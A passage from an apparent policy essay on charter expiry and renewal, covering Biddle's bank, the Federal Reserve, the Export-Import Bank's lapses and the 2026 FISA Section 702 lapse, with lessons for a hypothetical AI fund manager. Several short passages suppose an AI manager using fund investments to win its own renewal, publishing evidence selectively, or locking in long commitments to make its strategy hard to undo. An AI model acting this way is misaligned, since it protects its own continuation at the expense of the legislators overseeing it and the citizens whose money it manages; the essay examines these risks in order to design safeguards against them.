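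The pressure failed. In April 1834 the House voted against a new charter and for leaving the deposits where they were, and the pro-bank Whig Party lost heavily in that year's elections. In Hill's account, the contraction strengthened Jackson's claim that the bank served the wealthy. It also harmed merchants and borrowers who had taken no part in the dispute. Biddle's bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter, and in 1837 he was still asking the federal government to return its deposits.

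### Why the Federal Reserve's charters no longer expire

Congress did not create another central bank until 1913, when it founded the Federal Reserve and again chose a twenty-year term. The system's twelve regional Reserve Banks opened in 1914, so their charters would have expired in 1934. The McFadden Act, which President Calvin Coolidge signed on 25 February 1927, made the charters permanent.

Richardson, Park and colleagues give two reasons in *McFadden Act of 1927*. The first is that Congress had refused to renew the charters of the first two national banks, and this well-known precedent made the Federal Reserve's future uncertain. The second is that the Federal Reserve was popular. The American economy had grown quickly, recessions had been short, and bankers and politicians agreed that the system had done what its founders intended.

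Permanent charters were becoming normal in banking. Ordinary national banks also started with twenty-year terms, which Congress extended in 1882 and again in 1902. As the oldest charters neared their third expiry, the official who supervised the banks offered Congress two bills, one to extend the charters by another twenty years and one to make them perpetual. The House passed the perpetual version, according to *National banking under the Federal Reserve System*. Legislators had apparently concluded that they would always renew these charters and that the repeated votes achieved little.

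If Congress had waited to decide on the Reserve Banks, it would have debated their renewal during the Great Depression, and Richardson and colleagues think it might not have renewed them. Thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s, and many economists hold the Federal Reserve partly responsible. A renewal vote should make legislators examine failures like this, but the Depression was also a terrible time to risk having no central bank. Congress kept the system and reorganised it in 1935, without a deadline to force the decision.

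Congress made the charters permanent when the system's reputation was at its height, and soon afterwards learned much more about its weaknesses. The supplier of an AI manager would probably also ask for permanence after several years of good results. Those results might be due more to luck than skill, so a government would do well to refuse. The case for permanence is stronger for an institution like a central bank, where a lapse would do serious public harm whatever its record, than for a fund that can move its money into an index.

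### Payments to avoid a loss

These charters illustrate two dangers. The British government made the Bank pay to have its privileges extended, and Biddle used the assets he managed to seek renewal of his own bank's charter. Writers on modern American politics have mostly studied the first danger, although the payments now go to politicians' campaigns instead of the Treasury.

Fred McChesney (1987), in *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation*, argued that politicians can profit by threatening to take away what a company already has, because the company will pay them not to. He called this rent extraction. Economists had previously described political favours mainly as something that companies seek. From outside, rent extraction can look just like ordinary lobbying, because in both cases money goes from a company to a politician.

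The Independent Institute, a free-market research group, gives the example of used-car dealers. In 1975 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission to start work on a rule about their warranties. The commission issued a costly rule in 1982, the dealers spent millions asking for relief, and Congress vetoed the rule later that year. The institute concludes that legislators had sold the dealers protection from a threat that Congress itself had created. But this assumes that Congress created the threat in order to collect the money. Congress may have wanted to protect car buyers in 1975 and then given in to a strong lobby seven years later.

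An expiry date creates such a threat without anyone proposing a harmful law. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, applies this argument to American tax breaks that end unless Congress extends them. Only 15 tax provisions were due to expire in 1991 and 1992 together, but 69 were due to expire in 2010 alone. She cites one estimate that these regularly extended tax breaks are worth about $30 billion a year, most of it for a few special interests. That figure measures what companies gained from the tax breaks, which may be far more than they paid to keep them.

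Her most vivid evidence is anecdotal. A lobbyist said in 1995 that with temporary tax provisions "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage". The lobbyist would tell clients that even a six-month extension was unlikely, get a one-year extension, and sign them up again. A member of Congress, asked by a staff member why these tax breaks were not permanent, replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" Congress had repeatedly extended one of these tax breaks, a credit for companies' research spending, for almost three decades. When President Barack Obama proposed to make it permanent, Republican senators wrote to ask him to extend and improve it instead.

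Kysar adds that limits on campaign donations make repeated renewals more valuable to legislators. If a company may give only a limited amount at a time, a legislator can collect more from ten yearly extensions than from one permanent law. Senators and representatives usually win re-election, so most can expect to be in office to collect the later donations.

George Yin, a tax scholar, objected that legislators can also threaten a permanent law by proposing to repeal it. Kysar replied that this threat is weaker, because repealing a law takes votes and letting one lapse takes none. Yin also argued that legislators who make one tax break permanent can always collect donations for something else the next year. Kysar doubts this, because each legislator probably has only a few interest groups willing to pay large sums.

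The data on this last point are limited. Kysar analysed donations to senators in 2008 from political action committees, which collect and distribute campaign money. Committees that gave $5,000 or more supplied about 12 percent of the average senator's total from all such committees, and the median senator received only five donations of that size. This fits her claim that there are few large payers, but it does not show whether those donors wanted a tax break extended. A better test would compare each company's donations in years when its tax breaks were about to expire with its donations in other years.

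Legislators also had a budgetary reason to add expiry dates. Official estimates of a tax cut's cost cover a fixed number of years, so a cut that ends early looks cheaper. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argues that legislators used expiry dates to get around budget limits while expecting the provisions to continue. Orszag and Gale (2003), in *Sunsets in the Tax Code*, found that expiring provisions were mostly minor until the large tax cut of 2001. The spread of expiry dates is therefore not evidence that legislators wanted to extract payments, although Viswanathan concludes that the resulting uncertainty gave them the opportunity.

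How much legislators can extract in exchange for renewal depends on what law would apply after a lapse. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept that permanent law, and hardly at all on the temporary law itself. Jackson preferred state banks to Biddle's bank, so he could let the charter lapse, and nothing Biddle offered or threatened changed his mind. A legislator who would be embarrassed by a lapse is in a weaker position, and may be bluffing when threatening one.

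### A manager with no money of its own

An AI manager would own nothing, so legislators could not make it pay for its renewal as they made the Bank of England's shareholders pay, but they could still ask the company that supplied it to pay. The citizens who own the fund would benefit if the company cut its fee, but not if it donated to campaigns or put an influential senator on a retainer, and they might even pay for those favors through a higher fee. A supplier could also copy the Bank of England by offering the government a large sum at the start. The government would have to repay that sum if it ended the contract early, which would make dismissing the manager expensive.

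Legislators could also take the payment from the fund itself. If they renewed the manager of a $2 trillion fund on condition that it lend the government a tenth of the money at one percentage point below the market rate, the fund would lose $2 billion a year. The Bank of England's directors had a reason to resist such terms, because their own shareholders funded the loans. An AI manager has no wealth of its own for legislators to extort, but it would be giving away citizens' money, and its supplier might lose nothing by agreeing.

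It also would not prevent an AI manager from using the fund to secure its own renewal. Biddle's leverage came from the bank's loans, not his own wealth. A manager could similarly buy shares in companies that employ many people in an undecided legislator's district, or delay a sensible but unpopular sale until after the vote.

An investment fund has less power over the public than Biddle's bank had. Merchants in 1833 relied on loans that came due every few months, and they were in trouble as soon as the bank refused new ones. When a fund sells a company's shares, the company keeps the money it raised by issuing them. The fund could push down the price by selling quickly, but that would harm its own returns. A mandate that keeps the manager close to an index, as Norway's does, would leave the manager little room to reward or punish anyone.

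Whether an AI manager would try to influence its renewal is uncertain. Biddle had a salary and a reputation to protect, and he strongly disliked Jackson. An AI system might have no comparable motive, though its developers might train it in ways that favoured keeping clients. Even without a motive, repeated renewals could produce a similar result. If legislators kept the systems whose investments pleased them and dropped the rest, after several terms the fund would have a manager that invested in ways that pleased them, even though nobody had designed it to.

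## The US Export-Import Bank's lapse and its 2026 deadline

The Export-Import Bank of the United States lends public money to foreign companies to buy American goods. Its charter has had an expiry date since 1947. In 2015 Congress let the charter lapse, although a large majority of the House of Representatives wanted to keep the bank. The charter will expire again on 31 December 2026 unless Congress acts. *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that on 1 December legislators still had to decide whether to extend the bank's authority or close it.

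The federal government owns the Export-Import Bank. If an airline in a poor country wants to buy American aircraft but can't get a commercial loan at an acceptable rate, the bank can lend it up to 85 percent of the price, and the airline pays the rest in cash. The bank also guarantees loans from commercial banks and insures exporters against customers who do not pay. Between 1992 and 2025 it sent the Treasury a net $9.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2026). Supporters argue that it fills gaps left by private lenders and helps American companies compete with foreign rivals whose governments back them. Critics call it corporate welfare, and its biggest user has historically been Boeing, which presumably has little trouble finding private lenders.

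### What the charter allows after expiry

The section of the charter that sets the expiry date also determines what happens if the charter lapses. After expiry, the bank cannot approve new loans, guarantees or insurance. It can still collect what borrowers owe, honour its existing guarantees and manage its assets for "an orderly liquidation". Congress wrote this rule in 1947 and has kept it.

The rule suits a lender because borrowers repay on a schedule. A bank that makes no new loans shrinks gradually, and nobody has to sell anything in a hurry. Shares have no repayment date, so an investment fund under the same rule would keep its existing holdings, and its mix of assets would change as prices moved. A fund with 70 percent in equities and 30 percent in bonds would have about 74 percent in equities after a 20 percent rise in share prices, although nobody had decided to take more risk. Someone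 would need permission to rebalance the fund.

Congress has often missed the bank's expiry dates or put off the decision. In 1974 it passed four short extensions, one of which barred the bank from helping the Soviet Union while the extension lasted. In autumn 1997 it passed six in less than two months, including one for a single day. The Congressional Research Service's list of renewals shows several gaps between an expiry date and the next law before 2015, including one of 51 days in 1963, though all were shorter than the 2015 gap. *EXIM's Exit* (Matray, Müller and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes the 2015 lapse as the first in the bank's history.

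### How a minority closed the bank in 2015

The bank's charter expired at the end of 30 June 2015. Conservative Republicans wanted to close the bank for good, and one of them, Jeb Hensarling, chaired the House committee responsible for it and would not bring a renewal bill to a vote. Because the charter had an expiry date, he could let it lapse without having to pass a repeal.

The bank's supporters turned to a discharge petition, which takes a bill out of committee if a majority of the House (218 members) signs it. Such petitions rarely succeed, because members of the majority party have to defy their leaders to sign. This one succeeded with the help of dozens of Republicans, and in late October the House voted for renewal by 313 to 118. The Senate did not take up that bill, so supporters put the renewal into a large highway bill. Obama signed it on 4 December, and Congress backdated the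 bank's authority to 30 June.

The bank lost its authority for five months despite having far more votes than it needed, because members can vote only on a bill that reaches the floor. An expiry date gives great power to whoever controls the agenda. Hensarling objected to the bank itself and, unlike Dan Patrick in the Texas Medical Board dispute, did not offer to renew it in exchange for something else. An AI manager's authority could lapse in the same way if one committee chair can keep the renewal from a vote.

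### More than three years without a quorum

After the renewal, the bank still could not approve large deals or change policy, because doing so requires at least three members on its five-seat voting board. The board had fallen below three on 20 July 2015, while the charter was lapsed. Senator Richard Shelby, the Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, opposed all of Obama's nominees, and the bank did not regain a quorum until May 2019.

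Until then the staff could approve only deals below $10 million, less than the price of one new airliner. Matray and colleagues calculate that the bank's support for exporters fell by 84 percent. Companies kept applying at about the same rate, and by 2019 the bank had $40 billion of active applications, compared with about $20 billion approved in all of 2014.

The bank's approvals have still not recovered. They totaled $8.7 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, less than half the 2014 figure even before adjusting for inflation. Part of the drop is probably unrelated to the lapse, since foreign buyers need the bank most when commercial banks cut their lending, as they did after 2008. But the bank's inspector general found that losing the charter and the quorum had hurt its reputation. Customers doubted that the bank would be there when they needed it, and staff found it harder to arrange new deals.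 The bank's fees also did not fully cover its costs from 2018 to 2025, which the bank blames on the missing quorum.

Shelby's resistance to the nominees did more damage than Hensarling's refusal to hold a vote, but it attracted less attention because it involved no deadline. Opponents of an AI manager could use a similar tactic. If a board had to approve the AI's largest trades, opponents could stop those trades by blocking appointments to the board, even after the legislature had renewed the AI's authority. If the AI could trade without the board, blocking appointments would leave it unsupervised.

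Congress found a reasonable remedy in 2019. If the bank lacks a quorum for 120 consecutive days during a president's term, the treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the US trade representative join any remaining directors on a temporary board. This board can approve deals but not change the bank's policies. A fund could use a similar caretaker board, which could make ordinary decisions but not rewrite the mandate.

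### What the shutdown cost exporters

The shutdown gave economists an unusual chance to test whether the bank increases exports. Matray and colleagues compared American exports of products that had relied on the bank with exports of products that had not. They also compared American exports with other rich countries' exports of the same products to the same destinations. This second comparison helps separate the loss of the bank, which would hurt only American sellers, from a fall in world demand for a product such as turbines, which would hurt German sellers too.

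Each dollar of lost financing reduced exports by an estimated $4.50. Listed companies that had used the bank lost 12 percent of their revenue relative to other exporters, and cut their capital by 14 percent and their workforce by 10 percent. The estimates are valid only if nothing else hit American makers of these products in mid-2015. That is plausible, because the two groups of products had followed similar trends until then, the decline began just after the shutdown, and the results barely change when Boeing is excluded.

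The size of the effect on exports is harder to believe than its direction. The bank estimates that the $8.7 billion it approved in 2025 supported $10.1 billion of exports, or $1.16 per dollar approved, and it has an incentive to choose a high figure. Matray and colleagues point out that a dollar of exports typically requires only 20 to 25 cents of working capital, so a dollar of credit could support four or five dollars of sales. This is plausible for a small manufacturer with a short-term loan, but much less so for a loan that covers 85 percent of an aircraft's price.

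Other research found smaller effects. The Congressional Research Service describes a study of Boeing by the economist Efraim Benmelech, which found that the company's sales fell "only modestly" without the quorum. Airlines in developed countries easily found private lenders, while airlines in countries with weak financial systems had more trouble. Veronique de Rugy and Justin Leventhal of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, found that American exports were generally unaffected and concluded that the country does not need the bank. But national totals are a poor test of the bank's effect, because it supported less than 1 percent of exports in 2025. Its customers could have suffered badly without any visible change in the total.

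Matray and colleagues also found that the losses fell mostly on companies that had trouble borrowing elsewhere and on sales to countries where contracts are hard to enforce. Companies with easy access to credit hardly changed their investment, so the bank's loans had probably been a windfall for them. The critics seem to be right about many of the bank's largest customers but wrong about many of the others.

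The lapse therefore did the most harm where nobody could replace the bank. A public fund is in a better position, since many firms can run an index portfolio at short notice. An AI manager that held unlisted companies or buildings would be harder to replace, so a lapse in its authority would do more harm.

### What Congress changed at each renewal

Each renewal gave legislators a chance to fix the bank. The changes below are among the most important that the Congressional Research Service describes.

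| Law | New expiry date | Change | What it mainly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | September 1997 | Higher pay for up to 35 employees | Helped the bank to recruit |
| 2012 | September 2014 | An order to the president to negotiate reductions in export subsidies worldwide | Addressed a reason for having the bank, with little success |
| 2015 | September 2019 | A freeze on new lending if the default rate reaches 2 percent | Protected taxpayers, but crudely |
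| 2015 | September 2019 | A ban on rejecting energy projects solely because of their industry or fuel | Served fossil fuel exporters |
| 2019 | December 2026 | The temporary board | Corrected a fault |
| 2019 | December 2026 | A fifth of lending authority reserved for countering China and for selected technologies | Served both a national aim and the selected industries |

The temporary board is the clearest correction, although the problem came from how the Senate handled appointments, not from anything the bank had done. The order to negotiate was also sensible, since the bank would have less reason to exist if other governments stopped subsidising their exporters. But talks with China and other countries stopped in 2020.

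The freeze on lending addresses a real risk, because taxpayers stand behind the bank's loans. But the default rate that triggers it can rise when total lending falls, even if no more loans go bad. The rate rose from 0.86 to 1.02 percent in the year to September 2025, which the bank attributed mainly to lower total lending. With about $35 billion outstanding, roughly $340 million of further defaults would stop new lending, and the loan for a single nuclear power project could exceed that. An automatic limit on an AI manager could misfire in the same way if withdrawals made the fund smaller.

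The energy rule looks like a favour to a constituency. Congress added it while the Obama administration was restricting finance for coal, and it limited the bank's freedom to refuse such projects. The China program is more mixed. To use its easier terms, exporters must show that they face a Chinese competitor, unless they work in one of ten listed fields, which include AI, semiconductors and renewable energy. The program received 23.5 percent of the bank's approvals in 2025, or about $2 billion, while the law reserves $27 billion for it.

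The renewals also became less visible. Congress put the 2015 renewal in a highway law and the 2019 renewal in a large spending law, so a member could vote for either without taking the kind of public position that Hamilton expected repeated votes to require. The House voted separately on the bank in 2015 only because of the discharge petition.

### The deadline of 31 December 2026

The seven-year renewal of 2019 was the longest in the bank's history. The U.S. Senate's *Export-Import Bank Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Republican Kevin Cramer and Democrat Mark Warner, would extend the charter by ten years. A draft that a House subcommittee discussed in March would extend it by about five years. At a Senate hearing that month, Republican Bernie Moreno asked whether Congress should make the charter permanent.

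Business groups want the longer term, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for the Export-Import Bank* (2026) asks for ten years, citing the damage from the earlier lapse. The request is reasonable for a lender whose loans can run more than seven years, but it also shows how a lapse can weaken support for any deadline, as happened before the Federal Reserve's charters became permanent.

Most of the other demands concern the bank's own powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026) lists bills that would do the following:

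- raise the limit on the bank's total lending from $135 billion to $205 billion and add domestic production to its mission
- double the default rate that triggers a freeze to 4 percent, and leave up to $50 billion of the China program out of the calculation
- add civil nuclear energy to the favoured technologies
- allow higher pay for more of the bank's employees

According to the Congressional Record, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, introduced the bill with the higher lending limit, and Elizabeth Warren is a sponsor. Exporters also want looser rules on foreign parts and American ships, while shipping companies and maritime unions want to keep the shipping rule. Stanley's *Reauthorizing EXIM to Build Jobs in the United States and Africa* (2026) makes five recommendations on trade with African countries. Citizens Against Government Waste's *Export-Import Bank Should Not Be Reauthorized*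 argues that the bank subsidises large companies that could easily borrow elsewhere.

This debate is closer to what supporters of sunset clauses hope for than the Texas Medical Board dispute was, because it is mostly about the bank. But several of the proposals would relax limits on risk, and the loudest requests come from those who would use the extra lending. Taxpayers, who would bear the losses, are less well organised.

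The deadline has also given legislators a chance to question how the president uses the bank. In February 2026 Donald Trump announced Project Vault, a reserve of minerals that manufacturers need, and the bank's board approved a loan of up to $10 billion for it, more than the bank approved in all of 2025. At hearings in March on the bank and its renewal, members asked how Congress would get information about the project and how the bank would keep it from enriching officials or their families, including Trump's. John Jovanovic, the bank's chairman, promised to provide the information and to follow the highest ethical standards.

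In November, Warren responded to reports that the bank was backing away from a mining project in Kazakhstan that Trump's sons support (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on Reporting on EXIM’s Backing Off Investments*, 2026). An agency seven weeks from expiry has good reason to avoid a scandal, but there is no direct evidence that the deadline influenced the bank.

The date is badly chosen because it falls after the November election and three days before the new Congress meets. Members who are retiring or have lost their seats can vote on the renewal without ever facing the voters again. Congress also has little time to consider it. WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) lists the bank among the extensions that Congress must pass before the end of the year, along with government funding and the yearly defence bill. A government could avoid both problems by setting an AI manager's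 renewal date well before an election.

Judging by the past, a short extension seems more likely than a lapse. Congress already relies heavily on such extensions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* describes a stopgap law that extended dozens of expiring programs to 11 December, including flood insurance and grain inspection rules. A legislator who voted for that law is very unlikely to have reviewed each program.

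Even with a renewed charter, the bank could again become unable to approve large deals. Its board has exactly three voting members, the minimum for a quorum, and the term of one of them, Spencer Bachus, ends on 20 January 2027. If he left without a successor, the board would lack a quorum, although the temporary board would now take over after 120 days.

### The renewal of a similar lender in 2025

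Congress renewed the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) in December 2025. The DFC offers similar loans and guarantees, but uses them to support private investment abroad that serves American development and foreign policy goals. The renewal more than tripled its lending limit, to $205 billion, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress More Than Tripled the Credit Limit of an Agency* (2026). The blog also reports that the DFC's new commitments had fallen by 70 percent and that it had begun to disclose less. The fall in commitments may only reflect a slow year, but it is hard to see why an agency that was lending less needed a much higher limit.

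The Export-Import Bank's supporters have since asked for much the same terms. Schumer's bill would also give the bank a $205 billion limit, although the bank uses only about a quarter of its current limit. Another bill would raise the number of employees eligible for special pay from 35 to 100, as Congress had just allowed for the DFC, and a press release for the bill compared the bank with "peer institutions" such as the DFC. A company that supplied AI managers to several public funds could likewise cite the wider powers it had won at one fund's renewal when asking for them at the next.

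## The lapse of a US surveillance law in June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapsed at the end of 12 June 2026, after years of warnings that the country could not do without it. American intelligence agencies were still using its surveillance powers the next day, and they can probably continue until March 2027. By contrast, the Export-Import Bank had to stop making new loans at once when its charter lapsed in 2015.

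Congress passed Section 702 in 2008. It lets the agencies collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies, without a judge's approval for each person. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification setting out how the agencies will choose targets and handle what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, can approve a certification for up to one year. The government then sends the companies directives, which are binding orders to help.

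The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this surveillance. The targets also talk to Americans, so the agencies collect some Americans' messages, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Privacy advocates in both parties have long wanted to change that.

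### How the renewal failed

Every version of the law has had an expiry date. Congress renewed it in 2012, in January 2018 and in April 2024, the last time a few hours after the deadline (Lauenroth, 2025, *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*). The 2024 renewal ran for two years. In spring 2026 party leaders could not agree on another long renewal, so Congress passed two short extensions, and the second ended on 12 June.

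The House passed a three-year renewal in late April, but it stalled in the Senate. By early June a compromise with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement seemed possible. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the agency that regulates housing finance and was known for using that job to attack people Trump saw as enemies. Even Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was Trump's choice. On 5 June seven Republican senators, including Rand Paul and Mike Lee, also voted against an extension, as Knox (2026) reports in *Seven Republicans vote against FISA extension after bipartisan plan blows up*.

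On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). Only seven Democrats voted for it, and 19 Republicans voted against it. Supporters would have led by 217 to 199 if those Republicans had voted for it, or by 209 to 207 if eleven Democrats had switched from no to yes.

Many of the 218 wanted the surveillance to continue in some form. A majority probably supported the power that week, but not any particular bill to renew it. A sunset clause can therefore end a power that most legislators want to keep, even when nobody stops them from voting.

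The dispute over Pulte looks like hold-up because it had nothing to do with the text of the law. It was still reasonable to ask who would be director of national intelligence, since the director helps write the certifications and oversees the agencies. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and normally a strong supporter of Section 702, compared giving Pulte the power to putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". The refusal may have influenced Trump, who announced a permanent nominee, the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton, hours after the House vote, although Pulte would still serve for a short time. A legislature could likewise let an AI manager's authority lapse because it distrusted the minister who supervised the AI.

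Trump's demand was a clearer case of hold-up. On 17 June he wrote that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed the SAVE America Act, an unrelated bill on voter identification. This was odd because the surveillance power belonged to his own agencies. If he thought the lapse had left them unable to collect vital intelligence, he was taking a large risk.

### The permissions that outlived the law

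The surveillance continued because of a grandfathering rule in the 2008 law. Every court order, authorization and directive in force when the law ended remains valid until its own end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). They last one year, until 17 March 2027, about nine months after the law ended.

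During those months, the companies must still obey their directives, and the court can still enforce them and supervise the surveillance. The agencies can presumably add new targets too, since a certification approves procedures rather than named people. So the rule is much more generous than the Export-Import Bank's.

Without a new law, the court cannot approve another certification. From March the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Getting orders for all 350,000 targets within a year would take almost 1,000 orders a day, and many targets would probably not qualify.

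The president might also try to continue the surveillance without Congress. On 6 June two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. A government whose AI manager had lost its authority might similarly look for another law that would let it bring the system back, perhaps as an adviser.

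Before the lapse, legislators disagreed about whether the companies would keep cooperating. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, feared that the companies would lose their protection against lawsuits for handing over customers' messages. However, the law expressly keeps that protection in force for existing directives. Himes warned that nobody had tested the grandfathering rule in court. He was right about the present rule, but the court had decided a very similar question in 2008.

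That case arose after an earlier surveillance law, the Protect America Act, expired. Yahoo refused to obey a directive that the government issued while the law was in force. The court ruled that the directive was still valid and that it could still order Yahoo to comply. A higher court upheld the decision without discussing whether the lower court had kept its jurisdiction. Congress later strengthened the wording, according to the Brennan Center. The Center is a legal group that wants a warrant requirement, so it had a reason to play down the danger of a lapse, but the Congressional Research Service, which has no such stake, reads the rule in much the same way.

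A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of at least $250,000 a day. That is small for the largest technology companies, but they have little to gain by refusing. Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the National Security Agency, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that Congress had been irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk. No company is known to have refused since June, although a dispute in a secret court might not become public for some time.

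### A new deadline in March 2027

Congress lost interest once it was clear that the surveillance would continue. In July, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that members of both parties were in no hurry to renew a power that some had called indispensable a month earlier. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican from Wisconsin, described the program as "sort of dark, it's not really dark". Democrats had said they could support a renewal once the Senate confirmed a permanent director. Clayton has since taken the job, but Congress has not renewed the law.

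The grandfathering rule weakened hold-up, because nobody could credibly threaten to stop the surveillance that summer. It also let legislators vote against the extension with little consequence, and removed most of the pressure to reach an agreement afterwards. Both effects come from making a lapse less harmful, so a legislature cannot easily weaken hold-up without also weakening the pressure to agree.

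The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, so each side now cares which Congress decides. Himes, who is in line to chair his committee, wants to renew the law before then. Otherwise, he said, "it's going to be a very different 702" that Congress passes early next year (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who opposes renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to winning those reforms (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

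Republican Senator Mike Rounds has proposed attaching the renewal to the yearly defence bill, which Congress used in December 2023 to extend Section 702 for four months. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress in November, warning that delay would endanger lives. The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 others asked congressional leaders in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) to keep the renewal out of the defence bill so that members could debate reforms openly.

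Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the defence bill passed the House in July by only 216 votes to 212, under a rule that tied it to the SAVE America Act. By 18 November negotiators had not settled whether to include Section 702 in the bill, and in early December Congress had still not renewed the law.

If the surveillance had stopped in June, the sitting Congress would have been under great pressure to decide whether to renew the law. Because the surveillance can continue for another nine months, a newly elected Congress may decide instead. This is arguably better for citizens, provided the outgoing members do not pass the renewal first.

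### Do expiry dates force a debate?

Lauenroth argues that Congress should put a sunset clause in every law that gives the president national security powers. Such powers tend to grow, because courts defer to the president, much of the evidence is secret and legislators fear blame. Lauenroth notes, as Elbridge Gerry did in the First Congress, that a president can veto the repeal of a permanent law, whereas a majority in one chamber can let an expiring law lapse. A sunset clause also lets Congress offer the president a choice between a restricted power and none. Lauenroth concedes that even a minority can block a renewal, because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes.

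He contrasts Section 702 with two authorizations for war that had no expiry date. In 2001 Congress allowed the president to use force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September and anyone who had harboured them. Presidents have since invoked that law nearly forty times, for operations in countries including Niger and Yemen. In 2014 Barack Obama relied on it to fight the Islamic State, although most legal scholars thought it did not cover that group. Congressional leaders preferred not to vote on the campaign, so they would not share the blame if it went badly.

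The second authorization, passed in 2002, was for the war in Iraq. In 2020 the Trump administration used it to justify killing an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani. Both chambers voted to prevent further hostilities against Iran without their approval, but Trump vetoed the measure. In 2021 the House voted 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 law, but the Senate never voted on it. Lauenroth points out that if the law had been up for renewal, those 268 members could have ended it by themselves.

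They might have voted differently, though, if their votes had been enough to end it. Lauenroth himself expects that Congress would have felt overwhelming pressure to renew the 2001 law if it had been about to expire in 2014. He thinks the renewed law would have been narrower, but legislators who supported the war on the Islamic State might well have widened it. His broader point still seems right, because Congress did not repeal the 2002 law until December 2025, 23 years after passing it, and an expiry date would almost certainly have forced a decision sooner.

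Section 702 also differs from the war authorizations in that a court reviews the program every year. That review, rather than the sunset clause, may explain some of the program's better record.

The renewals have a mixed record. Congress made no major changes in 2012, and the renewal debate failed to bring out how much the agencies were collecting. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, began to reveal this in June 2013. Lauenroth accepts that leaks and investigations have usually started the public debate, but argues that a coming deadline makes it more serious. As evidence, he counts 27 articles with "Section 702" in their titles on the legal website Lawfare in 2023, when renewal was due, compared with five in 2018. That is a clear increase in attention, but mostly among specialists.

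Congress added rules on searches for Americans' messages in January 2018, more than four years after Snowden's leaks. Lauenroth sees this delay as a sign that the expiry date forced Congress to act, but the expiry date may equally have given Congress a reason to wait.

The 2024 renewal changed more. FBI staff now need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before they search for an American, and must write down their reasons. Political appointees may not take part in the approval, and the government must audit the searches. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Some of the drop is due to the FBI's own approval procedures, which Congress wrote into law in 2024, but the bureau may have tightened them partly because a renewal was coming.

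Lauenroth argues that these protections might never have passed as separate bills. The renewals of 2018 and 2024 won between 61 and 66 percent of the votes in each chamber, slightly too few to override a veto. But some members voted against the renewals because they wanted stronger protections, and they would presumably have supported a separate privacy bill. The totals are therefore weak evidence of how such a bill would have done.

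He also answers the objection that Congress grants wider powers when it knows they are temporary. He replies that the two war authorizations were permanent and went too far anyway. These examples show that legislators can overreach without a sunset clause, but a sunset clause could still encourage overreach.

His claim about openness has held up worst. To defend the program before the 2024 renewal, the government declassified a record number of documents about it. In 2026 senior senators from both parties asked the government to publish the court's March order within 15 days, but the order was still secret in December. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the government also missed a legal deadline in September to declassify an opinion by the same court, and calls the opinion potentially damning.

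An official who wants a renewal has good reason to publish evidence that helps, and much less reason to publish a critical ruling. Since June the government has not needed a renewal to continue the surveillance. In Lauenroth's theory, the president must choose between a restricted power and none, but the grandfathering rule allowed a third option, keeping the old power for nine more months. The supplier of an AI manager would have the same reason to publish selectively, and how much it needed to persuade anyone would depend on how soon a lapse took effect.

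### When a fund manager's power really ends

An AI manager could keep control of a public fund long after the law authorizing it lapses. Suppose that the law ends the AI's authority on 30 June but lets existing permissions run until their own end dates. If in March the finance ministry gave the AI permission to trade for one year, the AI could keep trading until the following March. If the ministry renewed that permission for a year on 29 June, the AI could trade for almost a year after the law lapsed. Legislators might wrongly believe that the AI had stopped managing the fund on 30 June.

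The fund's contracts have to survive a lapse, much as debts do in Madison's argument, but honouring them does not require the AI to make new decisions. Section 702's grandfathering rule protects "any order, authorization, or directive", so it preserved the power to choose new targets along with the companies' existing duties. A law for the fund could keep the contracts in force but end the AI's permission to trade on the day of the lapse.

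Even then, the AI's earlier choices would still affect the fund. A ten-year commitment signed a month before the lapse would tie up money long after a new manager took over. A supplier that expected to lose the renewal could use such commitments to make its strategy hard to undo, and legislators would notice only if they checked the contracts as well as the expiry date.

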